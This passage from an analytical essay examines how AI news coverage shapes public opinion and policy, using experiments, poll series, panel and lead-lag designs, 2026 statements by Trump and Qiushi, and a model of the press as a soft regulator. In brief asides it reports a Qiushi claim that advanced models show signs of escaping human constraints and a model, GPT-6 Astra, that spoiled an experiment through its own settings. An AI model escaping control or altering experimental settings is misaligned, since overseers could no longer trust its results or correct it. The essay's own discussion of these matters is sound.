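A test of corrections would also be useful. Researchers could show one group OpenAI's mistaken claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and another group the same claim with Bloom's correction, then ask both groups a week later what AI can do in mathematics. This would measure how accurate people's beliefs are, which most of these experiments don't. When people rate catastrophe as more likely after reading about it, we can't tell from that alone whether their beliefs have become more accurate.

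### Changing a belief without prompting action

People can also accept a message without acting on it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy competing political accounts of how AI and automation affect the economy, and recorded whether they signed real petitions on Change.org. Presenting AI as a political issue shifted people's policy preferences but reduced the potential to mobilise them.

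*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that AI's risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction had the least in every demographic group. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI, so they were looking for messages that motivate people. Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because reading five headlines can make catastrophe seem more plausible without moving people to political action.

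### From one reading to years of coverage

Most of these experiments measured beliefs minutes after a single reading, but people meet AI stories again and again, and the effects may fade or add up. Suppose each story raises a belief by $b$, and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated rise survives until the next story. After many stories, the total rise approaches

$$b + br + br^2 + \dots = \frac{b}{1-r}$$

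Hoes and Gilardi found an effect of 0.28 points on the five-point scale. If half of the rise survives until the next story, the total approaches 0.56 points as people read more stories. If nine-tenths survives, it approaches 2.8 points, which would take almost anyone to the top of the scale. Later stories must therefore have smaller effects than the first, or the effects must fade quickly. We can't tell which from a single reading, so we can't use it to estimate the effect of years of coverage.

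By 2026, most participants, including those in control groups, had read about AI for years before an experiment began. A small effect could therefore mean that people resist the news, or that earlier news had already persuaded them. *The As-If Machine* (2026) provides tentative evidence for the second explanation from topics other than AI. Participants used an AI tool to imagine how a distant policy problem might affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's text, this moved attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations on satellite cybersecurity but by only 0.16 on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. AI is now heavily covered too, so the effect Bingaman and colleagues found in 2020 might be smaller today. But the study compared only two topics, and other differences between them could explain the gap. For example, political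 ideology was more closely tied to opinions on science funding.

Paid participants also read stories that they might otherwise skip. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. If only one person in five would read such a story at home, and those people reacted like the average participant, an effect of 0.28 would average about 0.06 across the population. Outside experiments, people also see competing messages. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, participants who read both sentences fell between the other two groups, but the differences were too small to show that the messages had cancelled each other out.

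A wave of coverage also changes what everyone else is talking about, and no experiment on individual readers can capture that. Let $x_i$ be the number of AI stories that person $i$ reads and $\bar{x}$ the average across society. The person's belief might then be

$$Y_i = a + b\,x_i + c\,\bar{x}$$

where $b$ is the effect of reading a story yourself and $c$ is the effect of living among people who have read it, such as friends who bring it up, politicians who respond to it and editors who drop other subjects. The treatment and control groups live in the same society, so $c\,\bar{x}$ is the same for both and vanishes when researchers subtract one average from the other. The experiment estimates $b$, but one more story for everybody would change beliefs by $b + c$.

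No experiment can compare the same country after a year of headlines about AI causing human extinction and after the same year without them. As a partial substitute, researchers could persuade a group of local newspapers to run AI stories in randomly chosen weeks and compare what their readers believed. But the readers would still see the same national news and hear the same politicians, so the comparison would miss much of $c$.

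## Opinion polls before and after waves of coverage

Unlike experiments, opinion polls can track a whole country's beliefs as its news changes, but many other things also change between polls. If the later poll words its question differently, the wording alone may explain a change in the answers.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent US surveys that recruited respondents at random. All five found more Americans negative than positive about AI, but the share who were positive depended on which answers people could choose. In a poll that Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post, 42 percent called AI good for society and 57 percent called it bad. In a Pew Research Center survey that let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37 percent did so and only 9 percent said they were more excited than concerned. Tracking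 opinion over time therefore requires using the same question each time.

### Concern since 2021

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
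|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points in the year that ChatGPT filled the news, and then barely changed. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large rise. The later movement between 50 and 52 percent is within the sampling error, which is about 2 points for a survey of 3,488 people.

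This looks like a step up rather than the rise and fall of an attention cycle, but AI coverage hadn't returned to its old level either. Let $C_t$ be how far concern in year $t$ is above its 2022 level, and $N_t$ the extra coverage that year. A simple model is

$$C_t = r\,C_{t-1} + b\,N_t$$

where $r$ is the share of last year's extra concern that survives and $b$ is the effect of new coverage. If $r$ is close to 0, concern follows coverage up and down. If it is close to 1, concern accumulates, so another year of coverage as heavy as 2023's should have raised the total from 52 to about 66 percent in 2024. It didn't. Either later stories had much less effect than the early ones, or concern depends on the current level of coverage and stayed up because coverage did. Telling these apart would take a long fall in coverage, and there hasn't been one since ChatGPT.

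Responses to other questions followed a different pattern. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026. The news site Semafor reports that nearly four in ten chose "more harm", up from 31 percent in 2025. The improvement came while newspapers were publishing far more about AI's risks than they had before ChatGPT.

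YouGov, which polls an online panel that anyone can join, asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In November 2023, 43 percent were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023). A year later the figure was 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and by April 2026 it had risen to 45 percent (YouGov 2026). Each of these changes has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the dip is probably real. The dip would fit an attention cycle if stories about extinction became rarer after the open letters of 2023, but the available counts of AI news don't separate out those stories. Roser excluded such polls because volunteers may differ from everyone else, though this matters less for a trend if the same sort of people keep volunteering.

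A poll series that began before ChatGPT also shows increased worry. Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, commissioned polls asking people to choose between a statement about AI's tremendous potential and one about its significant risks. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2026. There was no survey between 2020 and 2024, so the rise could have come at any point in those years.

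*What does the public think about AI?*, a review by the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports mixed evidence on how attitudes are changing. One would expect this if general unease, judgments of harm and fear of extinction change separately.

Pew's national figure for concern has been flat since 2023, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. National coverage of AI can't by itself explain these opposite trends. The two age groups may follow different news, or the same news may mean something different to a person looking for a first job.

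### September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. His resignation set off a surge of attention to that risk. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections.

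Polls in 2026 worded their questions about AI and human survival differently, which can make their results look like a panic that came and went in about four months. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent of registered voters thought in late spring that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) in mid-September. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction.

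People could give all four answers without having changed their minds. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent might well say that it isn't likely, that it isn't a high risk, that AI could still end humanity, and that this is concerning. None of these polls gives an earlier figure for the same extinction question, so none of them shows a change.

Some of the coverage implied a change in opinion anyway. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. "Now" implies that they hadn't thought so before, and people can think something could happen without being terrified of it. In Jain's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their two most important issues, and only 6 percent of all voters did. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans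 see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented its poll as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", which invites readers to assume that the warnings caused the answers.

Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that coverage of the debate over AI warnings left people "uncomfortably short on answers". If so, people could have become more worried without becoming better able to judge the danger, and a poll that measures only worry would not show whether their judgment had improved.

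Publication dates can mislead too. Pew published figures on September 16, in the middle of the surge, showing that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but it had collected the answers in June.

One good comparison does exist, though not on extinction. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm went from 55 to 53 percent, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the margins of error of two polls, the margin for the change between them is

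$$M_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{M_1^2 + M_2^2}$$

The March sample of 1,397 gives a margin of error of 2.6 points before accounting for weighting. If the September sample was about as large, the change is a fall of 2 points, plus or minus 4 or 5, so a rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. However, the question is a poor measure of risk perception, because someone can become much more afraid of a future catastrophe and still expect chatbots to be useful in the near term.

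Opinions about the speed of AI development look similarly stable, though the polls differ in wording. In January, 59 percent of voters told Fox News's pollsters that AI was moving too quickly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Pew's figure in June was 63 percent (Mitchell, *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society*, 2026). In late September, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found 64 percent, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Most of that majority existed before Coxon resigned.

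The best sign of a change comes from YouGov's question about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61 percent of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023, while conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The 19-point rise among liberals is far too large to be chance, but some or all of it could have come before September, because the earlier reading is three years old. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

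So the surge probably made some people, mostly on the left, more worried about extinction, but these polls don't show how much more. There is no sign that it turned many people against AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. Even in Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Pollsters will have to repeat the autumn's questions to find out whether the extra worry fades.

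### Jobs, chatbots, electricity and parties

Worry about jobs is the strongest rival explanation for growing concern. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, half a year before the surge. In Pew's surveys, the share who expected fewer jobs rose over two years from 61 to 73 percent among adults under 30, but only from 69 to 72 percent among those aged 50 to 64. This matches how the two groups' overall concern diverged.

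But fear about jobs may itself come from the news. In YouGov's April poll, 64 percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, yet only 2 percent said they had lost work, hours or pay to it, and 74 percent didn't know anyone who had. Few people can be generalising from their own losses. They may have read about layoffs, or tried a chatbot and noticed how much of their work it could do.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to make people less worried about AI. Mitchell reports that the share of Americans who use them rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, while Pew's measure of concern barely changed. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Perhaps seeing what AI can do worries people, or perhaps people who follow AI closely both use it more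 and read more warnings. Across ideological groups, however, more worry went with less use. Liberals had become more worried than conservatives, but in March 2026 only 18 percent of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28 percent of very conservative ones, according to YouGov (2026).

Some of the concern is about electricity. ABC News reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres. In an early 2026 poll described by RealClearPolling, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest worry about AI, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job losses. A person who tells Pew that AI makes them more concerned than excited may be thinking of their utility bill, and coverage of extinction risk would not explain that answer.

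Party politics probably matters too. If liberals and conservatives had reacted to the same news in the same way, YouGov would have found more fear of extinction in both groups. Conservatives may have seen different coverage, or President Trump may have influenced them by calling warnings about AI a hoax. His remark can't explain the whole divide, since Pew had already found in June that 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

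People judge AI's effect on society more harshly than its effect on themselves, which suggests that the news plays a part. In YouGov's April poll, 46 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and 28 percent expected it to have one on their own lives. In a survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6 percent thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7 percent thought so for the average American. People learn about society largely from the news and about their own lives from experience. However, people also tend to think that they are luckier than others, which would produce part of the gap even without news coverage.

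Comparisons between countries raise the same problem. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35 percent of Americans called AI's current effect on society negative, 10 percent called it positive, and most of the rest called it mixed. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). People in these countries can use many of the same AI systems, so the systems' abilities can't explain the differences. News coverage might, but so might wages, trust in government or how much people feel they have to lose.

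### What people think AI can do

In its April poll, YouGov asked how AI compared with people who do various tasks professionally, now and in ten years. The table combines "somewhat better" with "much better" and "somewhat worse" with "much worse."

| Task | Better now | Worse now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% |
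| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 38% | 31% |
| Writing news articles | 20% | 42% | 24% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 54% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 52% | 14% |

The figures in the last column are the most likely to be underestimates. On most of these tasks, only slightly more people expected AI to beat professionals in ten years than thought it already did. Almost no progress for a decade would be a sharp break from AI's recent gains on SWE-bench Verified and Epoch AI's office tasks. Some respondents may have been expressing a preference, since someone who dislikes the idea of a machine running a business may rate it worse than a professional however well it performs.

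Some respondents also overestimated AI. Counting those who said "about equal", 42 percent thought AI was at least as good as professionals at writing news articles. Six months later, Epoch's staff judged that the short research articles from six leading models would all have needed revision. Research articles differ from news stories, but both require the writer to find the main point and get it right.

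Views on how AI compares with researchers at scientific research are harder to judge right or wrong. People who called AI better could now cite the disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture, though those who disagreed could cite the experiment that GPT-6 Astra spoiled with its own settings.

The public also disagrees with experts about AI's effects. When Pew surveyed both groups in 2024, 64 percent of the public but only 39 percent of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the country to be positive, compared with 17 percent of the public. This gap doesn't prove that the public is too gloomy, because AI experts know more about the systems but not necessarily about labour markets, and some have a stake in the technology. Nobody can yet check a 20-year forecast or a prediction of extinction.

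Polls also measure only roughly what people know. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that her team avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias" and often offers "not sure" as an answer, which around a fifth of people choose on some questions. In YouGov's poll, 23 percent weren't sure how AI compared with professional programmers.

### Following the same people over time

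Most polls interview new people each time. A panel study goes back to the same people, so researchers can check whether those who followed the news more closely changed their minds more. In its simplest form, the comparison is

$$\Delta Y_i = a + b\,n_i + e_i$$

where $\Delta Y_i$ is the change in person $i$'s concern between two interviews, $n_i$ is how much AI news they followed, and $e_i$ is everything else. The panel survey by Brewer and colleagues is of this kind. Its advantage over an ordinary poll is that stable differences between people, such as education or a cautious temperament, can't by themselves create a link between news and concern. They can do so only if they also affect how fast a person's views change.

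The autumn of 2026 would have suited such a study well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July, and reports the answers by party, age and use of AI. Both surveys came before the surge, so they provide a recent baseline. Surveying the same people again in the autumn and asking what news they followed could separate those who read about Coxon's resignation from those who didn't.

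Suppose concern rose by 8 points among people who followed the story closely and by 3 points among those who ignored it. The 5-point difference would be a fair estimate of the effect of following the story only if concern would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. This assumption is doubtful because people who were already becoming worried had more reason to follow the story. Some of the 3-point rise might also come from the coverage, if people who ignored it heard about it from others.

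## What policymakers take from the coverage

Polling firms can survey thousands of adults about AI every few months, but a national parliament has only a few hundred members, and few of them will answer repeated surveys. Most researchers therefore rely on public records. They compare the number of hearings, bills and speeches with the number of news articles, or compare the wording of official documents with that of newspapers. A few interview legislators and their staff or run experiments on them.

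Policymakers also learn about AI from lobbyists, expert witnesses, voters and other governments. If a minister and a newspaper both call AI development a race, the minister may have read the newspaper, the newspaper may have quoted the minister, or both may have heard it from a company.

### Speeches and official documents

Parliaments are talking about AI more, though still not much. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined speeches in 33 parliaments and found that the share flagged as concerning AI rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in 2026. The share of those AI speeches connected to work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speech about AI and work therefore tripled, from about 0.19 to 0.57 percent of all debate, while the rest of the AI debate grew by about 30 percent.

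This resembles the public's growing fear for jobs, which Quinnipiac's polls also recorded. Legislators may have been responding to voters, to news about layoffs or to what local employers told them, and speech counts can't separate these influences.

The European Parliament hardly changed how it talked about AI when news coverage changed. In *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (CAIS, 2026), Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that its narratives stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024, even after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members kept expressing confidence in AI's potential and in their ability to govern it. If they had taken their outlook from the press, they should have sounded more alarmed as alarming coverage increased after ChatGPT. But the Parliament was passing the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and had reason to stick to arguments it had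 already negotiated. The details of a law can also change without changing how members talk about it.

Politicians wrote only 14 of the 74 Swedish newspaper opinion articles that Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, found were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 and people from companies 15. The researchers also describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI. That doesn't prove its members were ignoring the subject, since editors choose whose articles to print and Sweden's rules were coming from the EU.

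Influence can also run from governments to the press. In *The making of AI society*, Köstler and Ossewaarde (2021) compared 19 German government documents with 47 articles from four newspapers, all from March 2018 to November 2019. The government presented AI as the key to Germany's future and said the country had to catch up in a global competition. The newspapers largely repeated this economic message, and all four called for immediate action. They also criticised the government's plans as vague and described its promise of "ethical AI" as cover for industry's interests. Conservative and left-leaning papers did not differ significantly.

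Köstler and Ossewaarde conclude that the German media largely adapted the government's frames. Some overlap was almost certain, though, because they selected articles that commented directly on the government's AI strategy. They also didn't test whether phrases appeared first in ministry documents or in newspapers. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis likewise found that company and government narratives influenced the French debate from 2012 to 2022, alongside some dissenting voices.

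Governments may also have copied one another. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, read 14 official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments told the same story, in which AI will transform society whatever anyone does, rival nations are already ahead or catching up, and national leaders must therefore act. But the governments wanted very different things from AI. Germany stressed manufacturing and ethics, France stressed human flourishing, the Trump administration stressed American workers and free markets, and China wanted AI to help maintain social order.

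Bareis and Katzenbach didn't compare these documents with news articles, so they can't say whether the shared story came from the press. Governments could have taken it more directly from each other's strategies. The German strategy papers that Köstler and Ossewaarde quote cite the American and Chinese strategies as a reason for Germany to have one.

### Hearings and emails

Companies can reach legislators without going through the press. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses testified for 15 hours in total and overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Since industry also supplies many of the sources in AI news, a senator who relied on these hearings instead of the news wouldn't necessarily have heard a wider range of views.

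Leach argues that the industry used the hearings to shape how senators understood AI and which rules seemed possible. That is plausible, but some of what Leach treats as misunderstanding was closer to the truth than Leach's correction. Leach writes that AI models copy existing knowledge and do not learn or produce it. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture was new knowledge, so a senator who accepted Leach's account would underestimate what AI can do.

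An experiment on state legislators gives more direct evidence of what gets their attention. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information or background about the organisation. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories engaged the offices as much as expert information did. Emails about ethical harm were as engaging as emails about economic competitiveness, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

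Legislators' responses to emails from a think tank suggest that a vivid news story about one person's false arrest could compete with a technical briefing for their attention. But legislators may react differently to newspaper articles, and responding to an email doesn't mean they would vote for a bill.

### Which moves first

To find out whether the press leads parliament or follows it, researchers can run a lead-lag test. They count news articles $N_t$ and speeches $P_t$ in each week $t$, then try to predict speeches from the past of both series:

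$$P_t = a + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k P_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k N_{t-k} + e_t$$

The first sum is included because a parliament busy with AI last week will probably still be busy with it this week. If adding past articles improves the prediction, so that the $\beta_k$ are not all zero, the press leads. The researchers then swap the two series to see whether past speeches predict articles. Economists call this a test of Granger causality, although it measures only prediction.

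*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) applied this kind of model to American data from 2017 to 2019. The table, calculated from Schiff's counts, shows how often three ways of discussing AI appeared in each source.

| | Tweets by the public | Tweets by Congress | New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total about AI | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 5,773 |
| Social and ethical effects | 5% | 28% | 68% |
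| Economic innovation | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| International competition | 4% | 13% | 69% |

Schiff found that the public's attention to AI predicted later attention in Congress, and this was the strongest relationship among the public, the press and policymakers. The public led only in discussion of AI in general or its economic side. Members of Congress mentioned ethics about as often as innovation, but the public's tweets about ethics did not predict what members tweeted, so their interest in ethics seems to have come from somewhere else.

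These results are weak evidence against the influence of the press. Members of Congress posted only about nine tweets about AI a week, and one newspaper can't represent all the news they saw. People often tweet about a story they have just read in another outlet, so press coverage could account for some of the public's lead. Schiff warns that the method can only suggest causes and that the data can't establish what happened in the 2020s.

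Later studies haven't filled the gap. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared parliamentary debates in several countries before and after ChatGPT's public release. The release brought heavy newspaper coverage and also gave politicians a product to try, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of using ChatGPT.

A shared trigger of this kind can also fool a lead-lag test. Suppose $L_t$ is 1 in a week when a company launches a major product and 0 otherwise. Newspapers report the launch in the same week, and parliament needs three weeks to schedule a debate:

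$$N_t = L_t, \qquad P_t = L_{t-3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_t = N_{t-3}$$

Articles now predict speeches perfectly three weeks ahead, even if no politician has read a newspaper. The press appears to lead politicians because it works faster.

*Triggered* (2026), a study of news and online communities, including an extremist forum, encountered this problem in real data. Where the model failed its checks in both directions, the study concluded that shared shocks or a badly specified model made the estimated order unreliable.

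One remedy is to subtract the events that could have triggered both series before comparing them. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026), which tests whether news outlets follow one another, subtracted the weekly number of recorded events so that two outlets reacting to the same event wouldn't count as leader and follower. A test involving parliament would also have to subtract events from earlier weeks, because legislators react more slowly. The event records come from GDELT, which finds events in news reports, so subtracting them may also remove some of the press's real influence.

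If a committee schedules an AI hearing two weeks ahead and newspapers preview it, the number of articles will rise before the number of speeches does, even though parliament prompted the coverage. Removing launches from the data wouldn't correct for this effect of announcements.

### Trump and Qiushi in autumn 2026

President Trump's public position on AI risk changed several times within about two months. On September 14, 2026, during a month when attention to extinction risk surged, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4, he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's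 "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The order is consistent with coverage having weakened the president's resistance, but several other things could have weakened it too. The midterm elections were near, and both voters and AI company leaders wanted AI to develop more slowly. An intelligence director also receives classified briefings, which aren't included in a count of articles.

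Trump's remarks were news, so coverage would have risen after each one even if earlier coverage had played no part in prompting it. With one president and four statements, no statistical test can show whether coverage influenced him. Records of what Trump's advisers read, and interviews about why they recommended a task force, would be much more useful than another count of headlines. The November 19 remark suggests that the president's tone had changed more than the policy had.

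The question of whether the press or the government moved first hardly applies in China, where a party journal is both part of the press and a channel for official views. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie think tank called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

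The essay is still useful for comparison. Two governments with very different news media both took AI's dangers more seriously in public that autumn. They may have been responding to the same progress in AI, or watching each other. The parallel makes American headlines alone a less likely explanation, though Chinese officials read those too.

### Subsidies after hype, inaction after disappointment

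One fear is that hype will lead governments to write rules or pay subsidies. Sun-ha Hong (2026), in *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future*, gives the example of a consultancy forecast that AI would add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion in economic growth, a range that politicians "may then treat as objective evidence" for spending commitments. Hong also says AI companies lobby for data-centre subsidies and then quietly withdraw when it is time to deliver.

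This opinion article doesn't prove its main step, which it qualifies with "may". A full case would need a budget that relied on the forecast, evidence that ministers got the forecast from the news, and benefits that failed to appear. Hong points to underused data centres in China, but these don't prove that building them was a mistake, because a data centre that is idle one year can be useful the next if demand for computing grows.

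MD Anderson's failed Watson project is a better-documented loss, and the centre belongs to a public university system. But hospital managers, not legislators, chose the project and dealt with IBM directly.

There is also no clear case of the opposite problem, in which officials stop preparing for AI's dangers once the press declares the technology a disappointment. In 2021 and 2022, when disappointment rhetoric was more common than hype rhetoric in leading American newspapers, the European Parliament kept working on the AI Act. AI winters are a related example, but they involved cuts to research funding, which is different from leaving a danger unregulated.

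Economic conditions make it hard to tell whether coverage of AI's disappointments led American states to hold off on legislation. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, Chinnu Parinandi reports that states were less likely to adopt AI policy between 2018 and 2022 when inflation or unemployment rose. Inflation was high in 2021 and 2022, so a shortage of new AI laws in those years could reflect lawmakers' worry about prices rather than the coverage.

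Inaction is also harder to document than waste. Auditors can check the accounts of a failed subsidy, but a rule that nobody proposed leaves no bill or vote to examine. Researchers would therefore find more examples of wasted money even if the two errors were equally common. To find cases of inaction, they would have to ask officials which rules they considered but never proposed, and why.

### Hype that entrenches the industry

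Accurate claims can still lead to bad policy. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue that hype is a problem because it entrenches the AI industry, not because it misdescribes AI. By entrenchment they mean that power and resources concentrate in the industry, AI spreads rapidly across sectors, and the public loses democratic control over its direction.

Chowdhary and colleagues reject the usual remedy for hype, which is to teach people to recognise false claims. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis (2025) proposed such "hype literacy" for policymakers, journalists and the public in *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, although they also wanted people to ask who benefits from a claim. Chowdhary and colleagues instead want opponents of hype to undermine the legitimacy of those who spread it and to build collective power for other ways of developing AI.

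Leach describes an older case that supports their argument. In the 1950s, University of California researchers developed a mechanical harvester that let large farms pick tomatoes quickly and cheaply. But the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs, and an organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a technology that benefited a few private interests. Many people dismissed such critics as opponents of progress. A better understanding of the harvester's abilities wouldn't have settled who should gain from it.

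Bareis and Katzenbach found that governments put large sums behind the futures they described in their national AI strategies, which makes those futures harder to abandon, whether or not the descriptions were right.

The best reply is that the accuracy of coverage still determines which risks get rules. Suppose a regulator has only enough staff this year to inspect either hiring programs for discrimination or advanced models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The industry may be equally entrenched either way, but the regulator needs to know what each system does and how much harm it could cause. If officials dismiss reports of a dangerous ability as hype, they may leave it unregulated, giving the company that built it more freedom.

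Opponents of the industry also need accurate claims. A town that wants to refuse a data centre has a better case if it can show how many jobs the last one brought. Chowdhary and colleagues define hype partly as portraying AI as transformative, and some of those portrayals are true. Policymakers need to know whether to believe a claim and, separately, whether it concentrates power even if it is true.

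### The press as a soft regulator

Coverage can also affect AI companies without any policymaker acting on it. In 2024, a social media post showed Google's AI search feature suggesting glue to keep cheese on pizza. News outlets picked up the story, and Google improved the feature. Apple apologised and began asking users to opt in after the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors had listened to private recordings made by its assistant Siri. After a Vox investigation, OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it.

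*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites these cases and uses a mathematical model to study when the press could keep AI safe without government. In the model, each developer makes either a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Each user adopts AI, refuses it, or follows the advice of a news outlet. A good outlet investigates developers and is right with probability $q$, but its users pay a small cost $c_i$ for the information. A bad outlet costs nothing and guesses at random. Over time, developers and users switch to strategies with higher payoffs.

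Let $x$ be the share of users who follow the good outlet, $b_c$ what a developer gains when a user adopts its product, and $c_c$ the extra cost of safety. From the model's payoffs, making a safe product is the better choice only if

$$(2q-1)\,b_c\,x > c_c$$

In one of the simulations, the good outlet is right 90 percent of the time, adoption adds 0.4 to the developer's payoff, and safety subtracts 0.1. The developer then does better by choosing safety if more than about 31 percent of users follow that outlet. If the outlet were right only 75 percent of the time, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

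Users also have reasons to stop paying attention. In the same simulation, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and gives up 0.05 to get good information. If fewer than about 30 percent of developers are safe, users do better by refusing AI altogether. Above about 88 percent, they do better by trusting every product and ignoring the news.

This model produces cycles. Good reporting makes unsafe products unprofitable, so developers become safer and users stop following the news. Unsafe developers then take advantage of the trusting users, and reporting becomes valuable again. Interest in AI safety can fade here because reporting has made developers safer, whereas in Downs's attention cycle it fades even if the problem hasn't improved.

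Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6 percent ended with every developer making unsafe products and every user refusing them. In simulations of smaller populations, where players sometimes changed strategy at random, they could escape that state.

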